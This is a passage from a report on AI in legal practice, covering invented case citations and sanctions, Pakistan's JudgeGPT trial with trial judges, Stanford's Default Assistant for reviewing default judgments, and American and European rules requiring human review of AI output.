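Proper checking takes more than half of the nine hours that the tool saved on research and writing, but the lawyer still finishes four hours sooner. The table also shows why she may be tempted not to read the cases, since skipping them saves more than twice as much time. Without AI, she would have read them to find something to cite, but now the reading comes after the brief already looks finished, so it is much easier to skip.

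Experiments on AI-assisted legal work partly support the more optimistic view. Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a general reasoning model, with a research tool that drew on legal sources, or without AI. Both AI tools made students more productive on most tasks, with significant gains of 34% to 140%. Students with the research tool produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while those with the general model produced more.

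The result counts against the claim that the savings always disappear. But the students decided how much to check, and they had no client or judge to answer to. If they checked less than a court filing requires, the experiment overstates the saving. Companies' legal departments have not settled the question from experience either. In a 2026 survey of legal department leaders that Williams cites, 83% could not measure whether their spending on AI was working.

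### Why sanctions have not stopped it

The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to deter many lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) noted with regret that Charlotin had recorded 116 cases by May 2025. Courts have since imposed much harsher penalties. In the trademark case with 14 invented citations, the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client in February 2026 and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs. Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog reports sanctions against two Tennessee lawyers over more than 24 fake citations, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that another appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026.

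These penalties may have prevented many cases, but they clearly have not been enough to stop the count from rising. There are several likely reasons.

Severe penalties are uncommon. LawDistrict counts a little over $1.15 million in recorded fines and other monetary sanctions, or roughly $1,000 per American case. Penalties for similar errors have ranged from a warning to a suspension. Sanctions are also a weak deterrent in many cases, because someone representing himself for the first time is unlikely to read about them in legal news and has no licence to lose.

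Courts also punish lawyers for invented citations rather than for failing to check, so most unchecked briefs go unpunished. Under the earlier assumptions, two-thirds of unchecked briefs contain no invented case. If judges and opponents notice the invented cases in a quarter of the rest, a lawyer has about an even chance of filing eight unchecked briefs without consequences. Each unpunished brief gives her another reason to believe that her tool is reliable or that she can spot its mistakes.

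A threat deters people only if they think about it when deciding whether to check. The students in Skitka's study made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, but lawyers are already accountable for what they sign. Schwartz and Kathryn Williams thought, for different reasons, that their citations did not need another check, and neither seems to have weighed the risk of a fine against the time a check would take.

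Some lawyers keep filing false citations after a court confronts them. The lawyer in the trademark case included another false citation in the answer to the court's first demand for an explanation. Wilson made her later filings after Aycock had questioned her in person, although Aycock had not yet imposed a penalty.

Courts could instead make it harder to file a citation that nobody has looked up, for example by requiring lawyers to attach the cited pages, as Wingate's staff now do. The copies would have to come from an official or established database, because LoDuca also attached copies, which ChatGPT had written.

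## A generative AI assistant for judges: the trial in Pakistan

Pakistan's judiciary gave trial judges an AI assistant designed for their courts and taught most of them how to use it, whereas the staff behind the withdrawn American orders had used general-purpose AI tools. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, in 118 districts. They built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges.

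The judges had volunteered, and the researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on using it in their work.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

### The assistant and the course

JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It draws on a database of 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes, which the researchers divided into short passages. When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT chooses search terms, finds the ten best-matching passages, and adds them to the question before the model generates an answer. Footnotes link to the passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases it has been given.

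This design should reduce invented citations, but real ones could still mislead judges, as they misled the physicians. The search ranks passages by keyword, so it can return a passage that contains the right words but addresses a different point.

The course on JudgeGPT consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting, and repeatedly checked the output against its sources. The instructors presented editing and summarising as valuable, low-risk uses. They warned that the model's output was especially likely to contain fabrications when judges asked general legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent. The general course covered search tools, machine learning and the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges to use JudgeGPT.

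### How much the judges used it

Forty weeks after receiving JudgeGPT, judges who had taken the course on it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and entered more than 200 prompts. Those who had taken the general course had logged in about 20 times and entered fewer than 50. Part of this gap came from homework that required judges in the JudgeGPT course to use AI, but the gap continued to widen after the course ended.

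About 70% of the judges answered the follow-up survey. Among respondents in the control group, who did not have JudgeGPT, 55% said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The figure was 13 percentage points higher among judges given JudgeGPT and the course on it (95% confidence interval about 3 to 23 points). The experiment therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges were already using, which for many was probably an ordinary chatbot.

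Mehmood and colleagues say that judges who took the course on JudgeGPT kept using it. These judges did use it for longer than the others, but the monthly figures in the paper's appendix show a steep decline. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, compared with 234 of 1,531 in May 2026. Judges may have moved to newer chatbots, or found JudgeGPT less useful once the coursework was over.

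### The 6.3% rise in cases resolved

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved 6.3% more cases. The figure is in the paper, but it does not come from comparing the three randomised groups. Pakistan's court statistics give totals for districts, not individual judges, and the latest available year was 2024, before the control group and the judges who received JudgeGPT with the general course started in February 2025.

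The researchers therefore compared districts. They calculated what share of each district's judges were among the 487 who started the course on JudgeGPT in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a higher share resolved more cases in 2024, compared with their own earlier totals and the national trend. They estimated that a district where every judge took the course would resolve 9,239 more cases a year. In the median district, about 20% of judges took it, which implies 1,848 more cases, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201. The paper's standard error gives a confidence interval of about 5.5% to 7.1%.

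That interval is probably far too narrow, because it doesn't account for doubts about the comparison. Chance determined which volunteers started first, but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and ten volunteer in one but only three in the other. If a third of the volunteers start in March, they make up about 17% of the judges in the first district and 5% in the second, mostly because more judges volunteered in the first. A senior judge who encouraged colleagues to take the course might also have pushed them to clear old cases. The researchers adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not for the number of volunteers. However, the comparison is supported by the districts' similarity beforehand, and by the fact that those with more trained judges did not pull ahead until 2024.

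A table in the appendix also lists, without explanation, values of up to 48 for the share of trained judges, which cannot exceed 1 as the paper defines it. Either the table is wrong, or a few districts with very large values could account for much of the estimate. The effect remained positive when the researchers left out one region at a time. But when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, the result was much less certain, and in the version with the most controls the confidence interval just included zero.

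The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average district has about 20 judges, so 9,239 extra cases would be 462 for each trained judge, an increase of about a third. These judges entered a little over 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, or roughly one prompt for every two extra cases. Perhaps they used JudgeGPT to write standard orders and reused each one in dozens of cases, or the course may have changed how they worked without the tool. It seems at least as likely that the estimate includes other differences between districts.

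The Decoder also repeats the paper's estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. The estimate assumes that each judge becomes a third more productive, so that eight judges can replace ten. Nobody observed a court employing fewer judges, and the cost figure excludes the labour needed to develop and maintain the tool.

According to the article, "most of the gains disappear" without the training. That is true of the gains in use of JudgeGPT, but the paper has no figures on how many cases judges resolved if they received JudgeGPT without the course on it.

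### What the quality measures could detect

According to The Decoder, the quality of rulings "held steady or improved". The paper's evidence for this is how often parties appealed and how the judgments read.

The appeals were to other judges within the district courts, and parties brought about 19 for every 1,000 cases resolved. At the median share of trained judges, there were an estimated 0.17 fewer appeals per 1,000 cases, with a margin of error of about 0.19 either way. Appeals did not rise noticeably, but they would be a poor sign of over-reliance even if the comparison between districts were sound. If trained judges adopted a wrong suggestion in 1% of their cases, and this doubled the losing party's chance of appealing from 2% to 4%, appeals would rise by only 0.04 per 1,000 cases in a district where a fifth of the judges took the course. That is far too small a change for the study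 to detect. The researchers had no data on how many decisions higher courts reversed, and they expect to wait several years for it.

The second kind of evidence comes from about 4,000 judgments that participants submitted through the course. The main analysis of the text covers only 259 judges, and the analysis of the share written by AI covers 191. The confidence intervals in the table are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

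| Measure of the later judgments | Control group | Effect of JudgeGPT with the course on it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text that a detector classed as AI-generated | 15% | +8.5 points | 0 to 17 points |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 | −537 to 329 |
| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 | −8.9 to 3.1 |
| Share of comparisons in which the later judgment was rated better | 42% | +17 points | 0 to 34 points |

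The researchers measured the number of legal arguments by counting references to statutes and precedents. Their result is compatible with a large fall, although the number held steady according to the press account. It would matter if judges were citing less law, but a judgment with fewer references may just be more concise.

The last row is the main measure of quality. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-5-mini, two judgments by the same judge, one from before the experiment and one from after, and asked which was better. The model compared them on clarity, the presentation of facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. To check its ratings, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. The lawyers agreed with each other in 73% of the pairs where neither called a tie, and with the model in 71%.

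The model is therefore about as good at this task as another lawyer. But neither the model nor the lawyers had the case file. Suppose a judge asks JudgeGPT whether a claim is out of time, and the answer counts the time limit from the wrong date. If she adopts the answer and explains it clearly, a reader who sees only the judgment has no reason to think the date is wrong. Her judgment could even score higher than her earlier work, because the language is better.

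The trial gives some evidence that AI did not make judgments less clear or less well organised, but very little evidence about whether judges adopted wrong suggestions. The researchers kept the conversations, so they could have asked experts to grade JudgeGPT's answers and then looked for the wrong ones in the judgments. But their published analysis used only what the judges typed, and the paper gives no error rate for JudgeGPT.

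The results also do not show that access to AI without the right training reduces the quality of judgments, though the appendix warns that it may. Judges who received JudgeGPT with the general course had higher ratings than the control group, but the estimate is so imprecise that it is nearly useless.

### Calibrated trust or more use

In the survey, judges rated their support for using assistants such as GPT in their work on a scale from 1 to 4. Support averaged about 3.5 and was roughly 0.2 higher in both groups that received JudgeGPT. Judges who had taken the course on JudgeGPT were no more favourable than those who had taken the general course, but they entered about four times as many prompts. As Lee and See would expect, a favourable attitude was not enough to produce heavy use, and the judges may also have needed to learn what to ask.

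Judges can support using a tool without trusting its answers. To find out whether the course calibrated trust, the researchers would have needed to compare how often judges expected JudgeGPT to be right on each kind of task with how often it was right, but they measured neither. They also did not record what judges thought before seeing an answer, so we cannot calculate how often judges corrected their own errors or resisted JudgeGPT's.

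The conversations do contain some evidence of better judgement about when to use the tool. Judges who had taken the course on JudgeGPT used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for general legal questions, than judges who had taken the general course. They also more often decided a point themselves and asked JudgeGPT only to write it up. In Lee and See's terms, their reliance was more functionally specific, because it varied with the task as the instructors recommended.

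The change was partial. General legal questions were still the most common use, making up about 40% of an average judge's conversations. In nearly a fifth of them, the judge gave the assistant a substantial part of the work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasons. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

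It is also unclear whether judges checked the answers. The platform recorded logins and conversations, but the paper does not report whether anyone opened the footnotes. The judges' course included much more practice than the explanation that helped Skitka's students, so it may have worked better, but the judges also had less time. They decided about 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or a little over half an hour per case. Reading two or three cited judgments properly could take all of that time.

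Using JudgeGPT for summaries, as advised, is also risky, because a judge who reads only the summary of a witness's statement will not notice what it leaves out.

### What British and American judges say

*Interacting with AI at Work* (Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, 2025) reports on three focus groups with 12 British judges, including five justices of the UK Supreme Court. The judges were generally interested in using AI to save time and money, but they wanted to keep the decision and the main reasoning for themselves. One judge could accept a "cheap and cheerful" tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take children into care.

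The British judges' views also depended on the court. One judge thought that setting out the facts in an appeal, where another court has already established them, was "extremely tedious" and a good task for AI. But trial judges have to decide which witnesses to believe, and a county court judge put fact-finding "very much on the human side of the boundary". JudgeGPT's users were all trial judges, so the British judges would probably worry about some of the summaries that the Pakistani course encouraged.

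A Supreme Court justice said that even after a judicial assistant has analysed the case law or prepared a chronology, the justice reads the cases and the individual documents before writing the judgment. A judge who checked AI output this way would catch many of its errors but save less time. However, the justice was describing work with human assistants in a court that hears relatively few cases. This doesn't show whether the same person would check as thoroughly when using a fast, fluent tool to handle 115 cases a month.

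*AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, a later chapter by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen on the same focus groups, adds a comment from a judge who doubted that a system based on prediction could reason as a judgment requires. The judge distrusted the system's process, and a good record of performance might not remove that distrust.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of American judges mentioned earlier, which was emailed to a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, over 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The Pakistani control group's 55% is much higher than this, perhaps because those judges had signed up for a course on technology.

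Random selection gives less protection against bias here because 78% of the sample did not reply. The share of AI users in the whole sample could range from about 14%, if none of the judges who did not reply had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may well have been more willing to answer.

The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* reports that US federal judges were more likely to use tools made for lawyers than general chatbots. They may therefore face less risk than a Pakistani judge who asks a general legal question, but the survey did not measure how often they check the answers. Rules on AI also differ between chambers. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three judges permit or encourage their staff to use AI, 20% formally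 prohibit it and nearly 18% discourage it.

### Courts with more staff and fewer pending cases

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union and 30 in England and Wales. Its trial courts had about 1.86 million cases pending in 2024, and their judges have little help with research or drafting. Mehmood and colleagues accept that the results may not apply directly to richer countries.

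Even if the 6.3% is accurate, a court with more staff should expect a smaller increase, because a judge whose clerks already prepare summaries and first drafts has less to gain from software that does the same. Faster drafting resolves more cases only if drafting is what delays them. If cases are waiting for expert reports or a free courtroom, the parties will wait almost as long as before.

The size of the backlog also affects how many errors a court should tolerate. Suppose an assistant lets a court decide 1,063 cases a year instead of 1,000, but leads judges to adopt a wrong suggestion in 1% of them. In a court with a long backlog, 63 more cases end each year but judges make about 11 mistakes because of the assistant, and some people would accept that. A court with no backlog would have decided every case anyway, so the assistant would only save its judges time. It would have a good reason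 to use the assistant only if the judges spent that time on work that prevented at least as many errors as the assistant caused.

The finding about training probably applies to other courts better than the finding about output, because it comes from a direct comparison between randomised groups and does not depend on the backlog. A court that buys an assistant and offers only a general talk on AI should expect many judges to use it little, and the rest to work out for themselves which tasks suit it. But teaching judges to use a tool more helps only if the tool is accurate enough for the tasks they give it, and the Pakistani trial did not measure that.

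A court with more staff could measure how often judges adopt the assistant's wrong suggestions. It could have experienced lawyers search the assistant's records for 50 answers that were wrong on a point that mattered, then check how many of those errors reached the judgment. This would be more efficient than reading the files behind a random sample of judgments, because if judges adopted wrong suggestions in 1% of cases, 200 files would contain about two examples.

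## An assistant for checking default judgments

The Default Assistant, an AI tool from researchers at Stanford University, checks the papers that debt collectors file when they ask a court for judgment against someone who has not responded. Its job is narrower than JudgeGPT's, and the researchers have measured how often it is wrong, which the team behind JudgeGPT has not done.

### When the defendant does not answer

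A creditor who sues over an unpaid debt can ask for a default judgment if the defendant does not answer in time. With that judgment, the creditor can take part of the defendant's wages, take money from the defendant's bank account or place a claim on the defendant's property. According to the research group Debt Collection Lab, some defendants may never have received proper notice of the lawsuit, and others may not know how to respond.

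Many of these creditors are debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lender. The defendant may not recognise the company's name, and the company may hold few records of the debt. Debt Collection Lab's *More Paper in California* explains that a 2013 California law requires debt buyers to provide business records and a sworn declaration before they can get a default judgment. But when the defendant does not read these documents, the court's own check is the only safeguard against a judgment for the wrong amount or on a debt that is too old.

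*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes how little time the Superior Court of Los Angeles County (SCLAC) has for that check. Defendants respond in only 6% of its debt collection cases. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and staff lawyers spend an estimated four minutes on each, though an average file has about 55 pages.

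The researchers audited 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had a major defect that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had an inconsistency that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had an error that the creditor should have corrected first. The 4% is only seven or eight cases, but at the same rate, 30,000 requests a year would lead to about 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused.

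### What the assistant checks

The researchers and the court's judges and lawyers agreed on seven requirements:

- Amount requested: the creditor does not ask for more than the complaint did.
- Agreement to the debt: the complaint includes a contract, or a monthly statement showing a purchase, payment or balance transfer.
- Sworn declaration: someone with personal knowledge of the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
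- Balance: the complaint states how much the defendant owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and sworn evidence supports the figure.
- Last payment: the complaint gives the date of the last payment, sworn evidence supports it, and the creditor sued within four years of that date.
- Address: the complaint gives the defendant's name and last known address from the original lender's records, and sworn evidence supports the address.
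- Chain of title: the complaint names every company that bought the debt after the lender wrote it off, and sworn evidence supports the sequence of sales.

Most requirements break down into smaller questions, and a case fails the requirement if it fails any of them. The assistant answers each question in five steps.

1. Software converts the PDF files into text, keeping tables intact, and stores each page separately.
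2. A search finds the 4 or 10 pages most relevant to the question.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables needed to answer it.
4. Ordinary software looks for each of these in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards any that it cannot find.
5. The model receives the surviving passages and generates a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

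In the paper's example, the question is whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. The reviewer sees the recommendation "Satisfied", an explanation giving the date as 4 December 2022, and the sentence from page 2 of the complaint that contains the date. She can open that page with the passage highlighted. She then has to choose "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" herself.

The fourth step should prevent invented quotations like those in the withdrawn court orders, but it cannot show whether a quotation is enough to answer the question. Suppose a bank statement on page 40 shows that the last payment was really in 2018. If the search misses page 40, the assistant can cite a genuine sentence and still recommend accepting a claim that is too old. The reviewer would discover the mistake only by reading pages the assistant had not cited. Worledge and colleagues report that the search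 rarely missed relevant pages, but they base this on the 20 cases they used to develop the assistant.

### The test with law students

The researchers recruited 66 law students, who were new to this work. A lawyer from the court helped design their 80 minutes of training. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes for each. Both groups had the same files and checklist of questions.

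Three trained research assistants reviewed each case separately, and the researchers treated the majority view as the right answer. The table shows how often the students and the assistant matched that answer.

| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 92% | 93% |
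| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

According to the paper, the students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate than the others, which amounts to about 46% fewer errors. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that the assistant can reduce errors by 53% and reviewing time by 33%. Those figures match the best results for single requirements, not the averages, in an earlier version of the paper, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026).

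The assistant reduced the time students took by an average of 25.9%. The published figures imply that students took nearly six minutes per case without it and a little over four with it, so even the assisted students were slightly slower than the court's lawyers. The largest savings, of 30% to 34%, came on requirements that made students search several pages for a particular fact. The saving on tracing the chain of title, which takes more reasoning, was 18% and not statistically significant.

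The students with the assistant did only about one percentage point better than the assistant alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The caseworkers and physicians in earlier studies, by contrast, would have done better by always following an equally good system. This study is good evidence that the assistant helps reviewers, but weak evidence that a reviewer with the assistant does better than the assistant alone.

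Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key. Two research assistants working separately agreed on the last payment in only 88% of cases, the same as the assisted students' accuracy. The paper also does not explain why its analysis covers 204 reviews from each group, when 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792 in total.

#### Following wrong advice

Worledge and colleagues define over-reliance as following a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students got right. They found "few cases per requirement", but the cases appeared across the requirements, and they think over-reliance will be hard to eliminate.

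The reported percentages give rough error counts. Each group made 1,428 decisions, from 204 reviews of seven requirements. The assistant was wrong on about 106 of them, students working alone on about 167, and students with the assistant on about 91. According to the paper, assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they followed fewer than 53 of the 106. At least 39 of their 91 errors must have come when the assistant was right, mostly because they overruled it. These students relied too little on the assistant in some cases and too much in others.

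The assisted group got about 76 more decisions right, so correct advice must have fixed about 76 more errors than wrong advice caused. If wrong advice caused 20 errors, for example, correct advice fixed about 96. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the comparison does not show how often individuals corrected their errors or resisted wrong advice.

#### Fewer valid claims rejected

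The average accuracy figures combine two kinds of mistake that harm different people. Rejecting valid papers delays the creditor, while missing a defect can cost the defendant money he does not owe. The counts below are also calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements wrongly rejected, of 1,339 that the papers met | 145 | 77 |
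| Defects missed, of 89 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections, but the court's problem seems to be wrong approvals. The researchers chose about half of their cases because a creditor had requested judgment, regardless of the outcome. The court granted all of those requests, although six had major defects.

The court therefore needs help mainly with catching defects, but the study provides much less evidence that the assistant helps with this. Of the eight additional defects that students caught with the assistant, six concerned the amount requested, which a reviewer can check by comparing two documents. In the 11 reviews of cases with a major defect, students caught it eight times without the assistant and nine times with it.

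The students working alone may have caught so many defects because of the checklist and the extra time. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the court has no standard checklist. The court could adopt one without buying AI, but the study does not show how much of the benefit a checklist alone would bring.

### Citations as a defence against automation bias

Worledge and colleagues gave the assistant citations partly to limit automation bias. They point to research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while evidence that let people check the advice could reduce that reliance. The assistant also breaks each requirement into small questions and leaves the reviewer to decide each answer. The students in Skitka's study missed events when their aid was silent. This assistant gives a recommendation on every question, so the reviewer always has a specific claim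 to check.

The study cannot show which of these choices helped, because one group saw recommendations, explanations and quotations together and the other saw none. To isolate the effect of the quotations, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw recommendations without them. A fourth group could have seen the quotations without a recommendation, which might have saved most of the time without suggesting an answer. The paper does not report how often students opened the cited pages.

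An experiment by Nielsen (2025) shows why features are worth testing separately. AI highlighting made law students more efficient at a legal task, but AI summaries alone made no difference. The two together helped less than highlighting alone.

Citations also make some recommendations much easier to check than others. If the assistant recommends "Satisfied", the reviewer can look at the passage it cites. If it recommends "Not Satisfied" because it found no evidence, it has no passage to cite, and she may have to search all 55 pages to be sure. Under time pressure, she might accept or dismiss the recommendation without searching.

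### What could change in daily use

At four minutes per case, a lawyer at the court could review 100 cases in just under seven hours. She would see well over 1,000 recommendations, and if the audit is typical, about four of the cases would have a major defect. If the assistant missed the defect in one in five of those cases, she would encounter a missed defect less than once a day. Parasuraman's work on complacency suggests that she would check less closely as the weeks passed. The students used the assistant for only one session, and Worledge and colleagues warn that months of use could lead to over-reliance or under-reliance.

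A growing caseload may also use up the time saved. Debt collection filings at the court are rising, and the researchers expect that debt buyers may use AI to file even more. Cutting reviewing time by a quarter would save about 500 hours a year, which the court could spend on more careful checks or on more cases. If managers cut the allowance to three minutes per case, reviewers would lose time they need to catch the assistant's mistakes.

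In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers noticed the invented cases, but a defendant who never answered will not notice a missing document. He may first hear of the judgment when his employer starts withholding his wages. A creditor whose valid request is refused has good reason to complain. The court would therefore hear much more about valid requests that were wrongly flagged than about defects the assistant missed, and its staff could come to think the assistant too strict even if it was too lenient.

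In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, the California judge Karin Schwartz (2026) considers default judgments a good use for AI because much of the review is structured, but she warns that an error in a court-wide tool would recur far more consistently than one judge's error. This matters more when a few companies file many similar cases. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that a single debt buyer filed 23% of the 2025 debt cases in four states with available data. If the assistant misread that company's standard form, it could make the same mistake thousands of times. But a repeated mistake is easier to find in an audit and correct than scattered lapses by tired staff.

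Judge Schwartz also suggests a similar tool for lawyers to use before they file. It would save everyone work on simple errors, but if it had the same weaknesses as the court's assistant, the defects that reached the court would tend to be ones that assistant also missed.

Even a perfect assistant would check only whether the papers meet the seven listed requirements, which do not include whether the defendant received notice of the lawsuit. Debt Collection Lab reports that some affidavits of debt may be signed by someone who probably knows nothing about the case. The research assistants found no defective declarations in the 188 cases, but they had only the papers to judge from.

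### Deployment

The Default Assistant does not appear to be in routine use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, and the earlier version of their paper says this will come before any permanent deployment. In August 2026, Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) announced a grant to test the assistant and other tools in real court settings. The court is also trying another product, Learned Hand, which summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that half a dozen civil judges got access to it in February.

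The year-long study will need its own way to find missed defects, because few defendants will report them. The court could check a random sample of the approved cases, a method lawyers use in document review. If 4% of requests have a major defect and reviewers catch nine in 11 of them, as the assisted students did, about seven in every 1,000 approved cases would contain one. The research assistants took 14 minutes per case, so a single careful reading of 1,000 approved cases would take about 235 hours.

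## Rules that require a person to review AI output

The Default Assistant leaves every decision to a human reviewer, and most legal rules about AI also depend on one. These rules seldom mention trust because law governs what people do. They require someone to understand the system, check its output and take responsibility for the result. Together, these requirements come close to a duty of appropriate reliance.

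| Rule | Who has the duty | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Opinion 512, American Bar Association | Lawyers, as national guidance | Issued in July 2024 |
| Part 161, New York | Lawyers and parties who file papers in state courts | In force since June 2026 |
| Interim policy, New York | State judges and court staff | In force since October 2025 |
| SB 574, California | Lawyers and arbitrators | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
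| Article 14, EU AI Act | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 22, EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Has applied since 2018 |

### Lawyers

The American Bar Association is a voluntary body whose model rules of conduct most states adapt. In Formal Opinion 512, it advised lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can and cannot do, and to verify its output as far as the tool and the task require. A lawyer can verify less if earlier tests of the tool give her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

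The opinion's example is a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts. If she has checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts themselves and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the others. The opinion does not specify how many summaries she should check. If she checks 20 and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, which would mean 70 bad summaries in a set of 500. She would need to check about 300 summaries, all without errors, to be confident that the rate was below 1%.

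The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules. Part 161 has no such allowance for testing. Its statewide policy is that judges should not prohibit AI in court papers or make people disclose its use. The duty to review AI-assisted papers is in a model rule that each judge may adopt or ignore. However, in a notice to lawyers, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) described the review as a requirement of Part 161.

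The difference may matter little, because anyone who signs a court paper in New York already certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument. Where a judge has adopted the model rule, the signer also certifies having carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A real case cited for something it did not decide is not obviously fabricated, so the older duties would have to cover that error.

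The committee that drafted Part 161 gave its reasons in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). It thought a ban would be hard to obey, since people can use AI without knowing it, and it wanted to prevent a patchwork of rules from individual judges. It also argued that if people carefully review every paper, there is no reason to ban AI or require disclosure. It did not expect people to evade the duty to review, and thought the model rule would mainly make them aware that AI invents things. The argument is valid, but it assumes that people will review carefully, which Skitka's students often failed to do even when she told them they had to.

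Under the final text of California's SB 574, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must tell the court when they have used generative AI in a document. They must also take reasonable steps to verify the output, and may not file any citation that a responsible lawyer has not "personally verified", whether or not it came from AI. Both chambers of the legislature passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney AI Guardrail Bill Advances to Newsom's Desk*, and it should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new Californian laws.

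The law does not define "personally verified". An earlier version would have required lawyers to have "personally read and verified" each citation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). In the example above of a brief with 20 cases, reading them took five hours and confirming that they existed took 20 minutes. A lawyer now has some basis to argue that confirming the cases exist is enough.

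The rule on citations has two other weaknesses. It appears to cover only lawyers, although people without lawyers were responsible for most of the recorded American cases. Also, a court cannot impose a sanction under the amended section if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper within 21 days of a formal challenge. A lawyer can therefore skip the check and fix the paper only if someone challenges it, though the State Bar might still discipline her.

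Disclosure of AI use helps a judge less as more lawyers use AI. If one brief in ten comes with a disclosure, she knows which briefs to check first, but if nearly all of them do, she learns very little from it.

### Judges and court staff

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to every judge and employee of the state courts. They may use only generative AI products that the courts' technology division has approved, and they must complete a training course first. They must thoroughly review what a product generates, and judges may not delegate their decisions to it.

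The division approves products as safe "from a technological standpoint", which does not mean that they suit a particular task. The first list of approved products included the free version of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but under the same policy general-purpose AI is not suitable for legal research or writing. The policy therefore encourages what Lee and See call functional specificity, although it gives no error rates for the tasks it permits.

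Summarising is one of those tasks, and the policy recommends it as possibly one of AI's most valuable uses because it saves so much reading. Staff must check a summary against the original if colleagues will rely on it or the public will see it. A judge who has Copilot summarise a long affidavit for her own use must still review the summary for accuracy, but the policy does not expressly require her to compare it with the affidavit. She would need to do that to notice anything the summary left out.

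The courts tested Copilot Chat for two months with more than 200 judges and employees, and the drafting committee reports that most of the feedback was positive. As in the Pakistani trial, this is evidence of the participants' attitudes but does not show how often the answers were wrong.

California's SB 574 mentions judicial officers in its title but imposes no new duties on them. The version before the Assembly committee would have required judges to disclose any reliance on generative AI in researching or drafting a decision. Legislators replaced this requirement with an instruction to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepare for them, and should consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public. California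 will therefore require lawyers to tell the judge about their use of AI, but will not require the same disclosure from judges.

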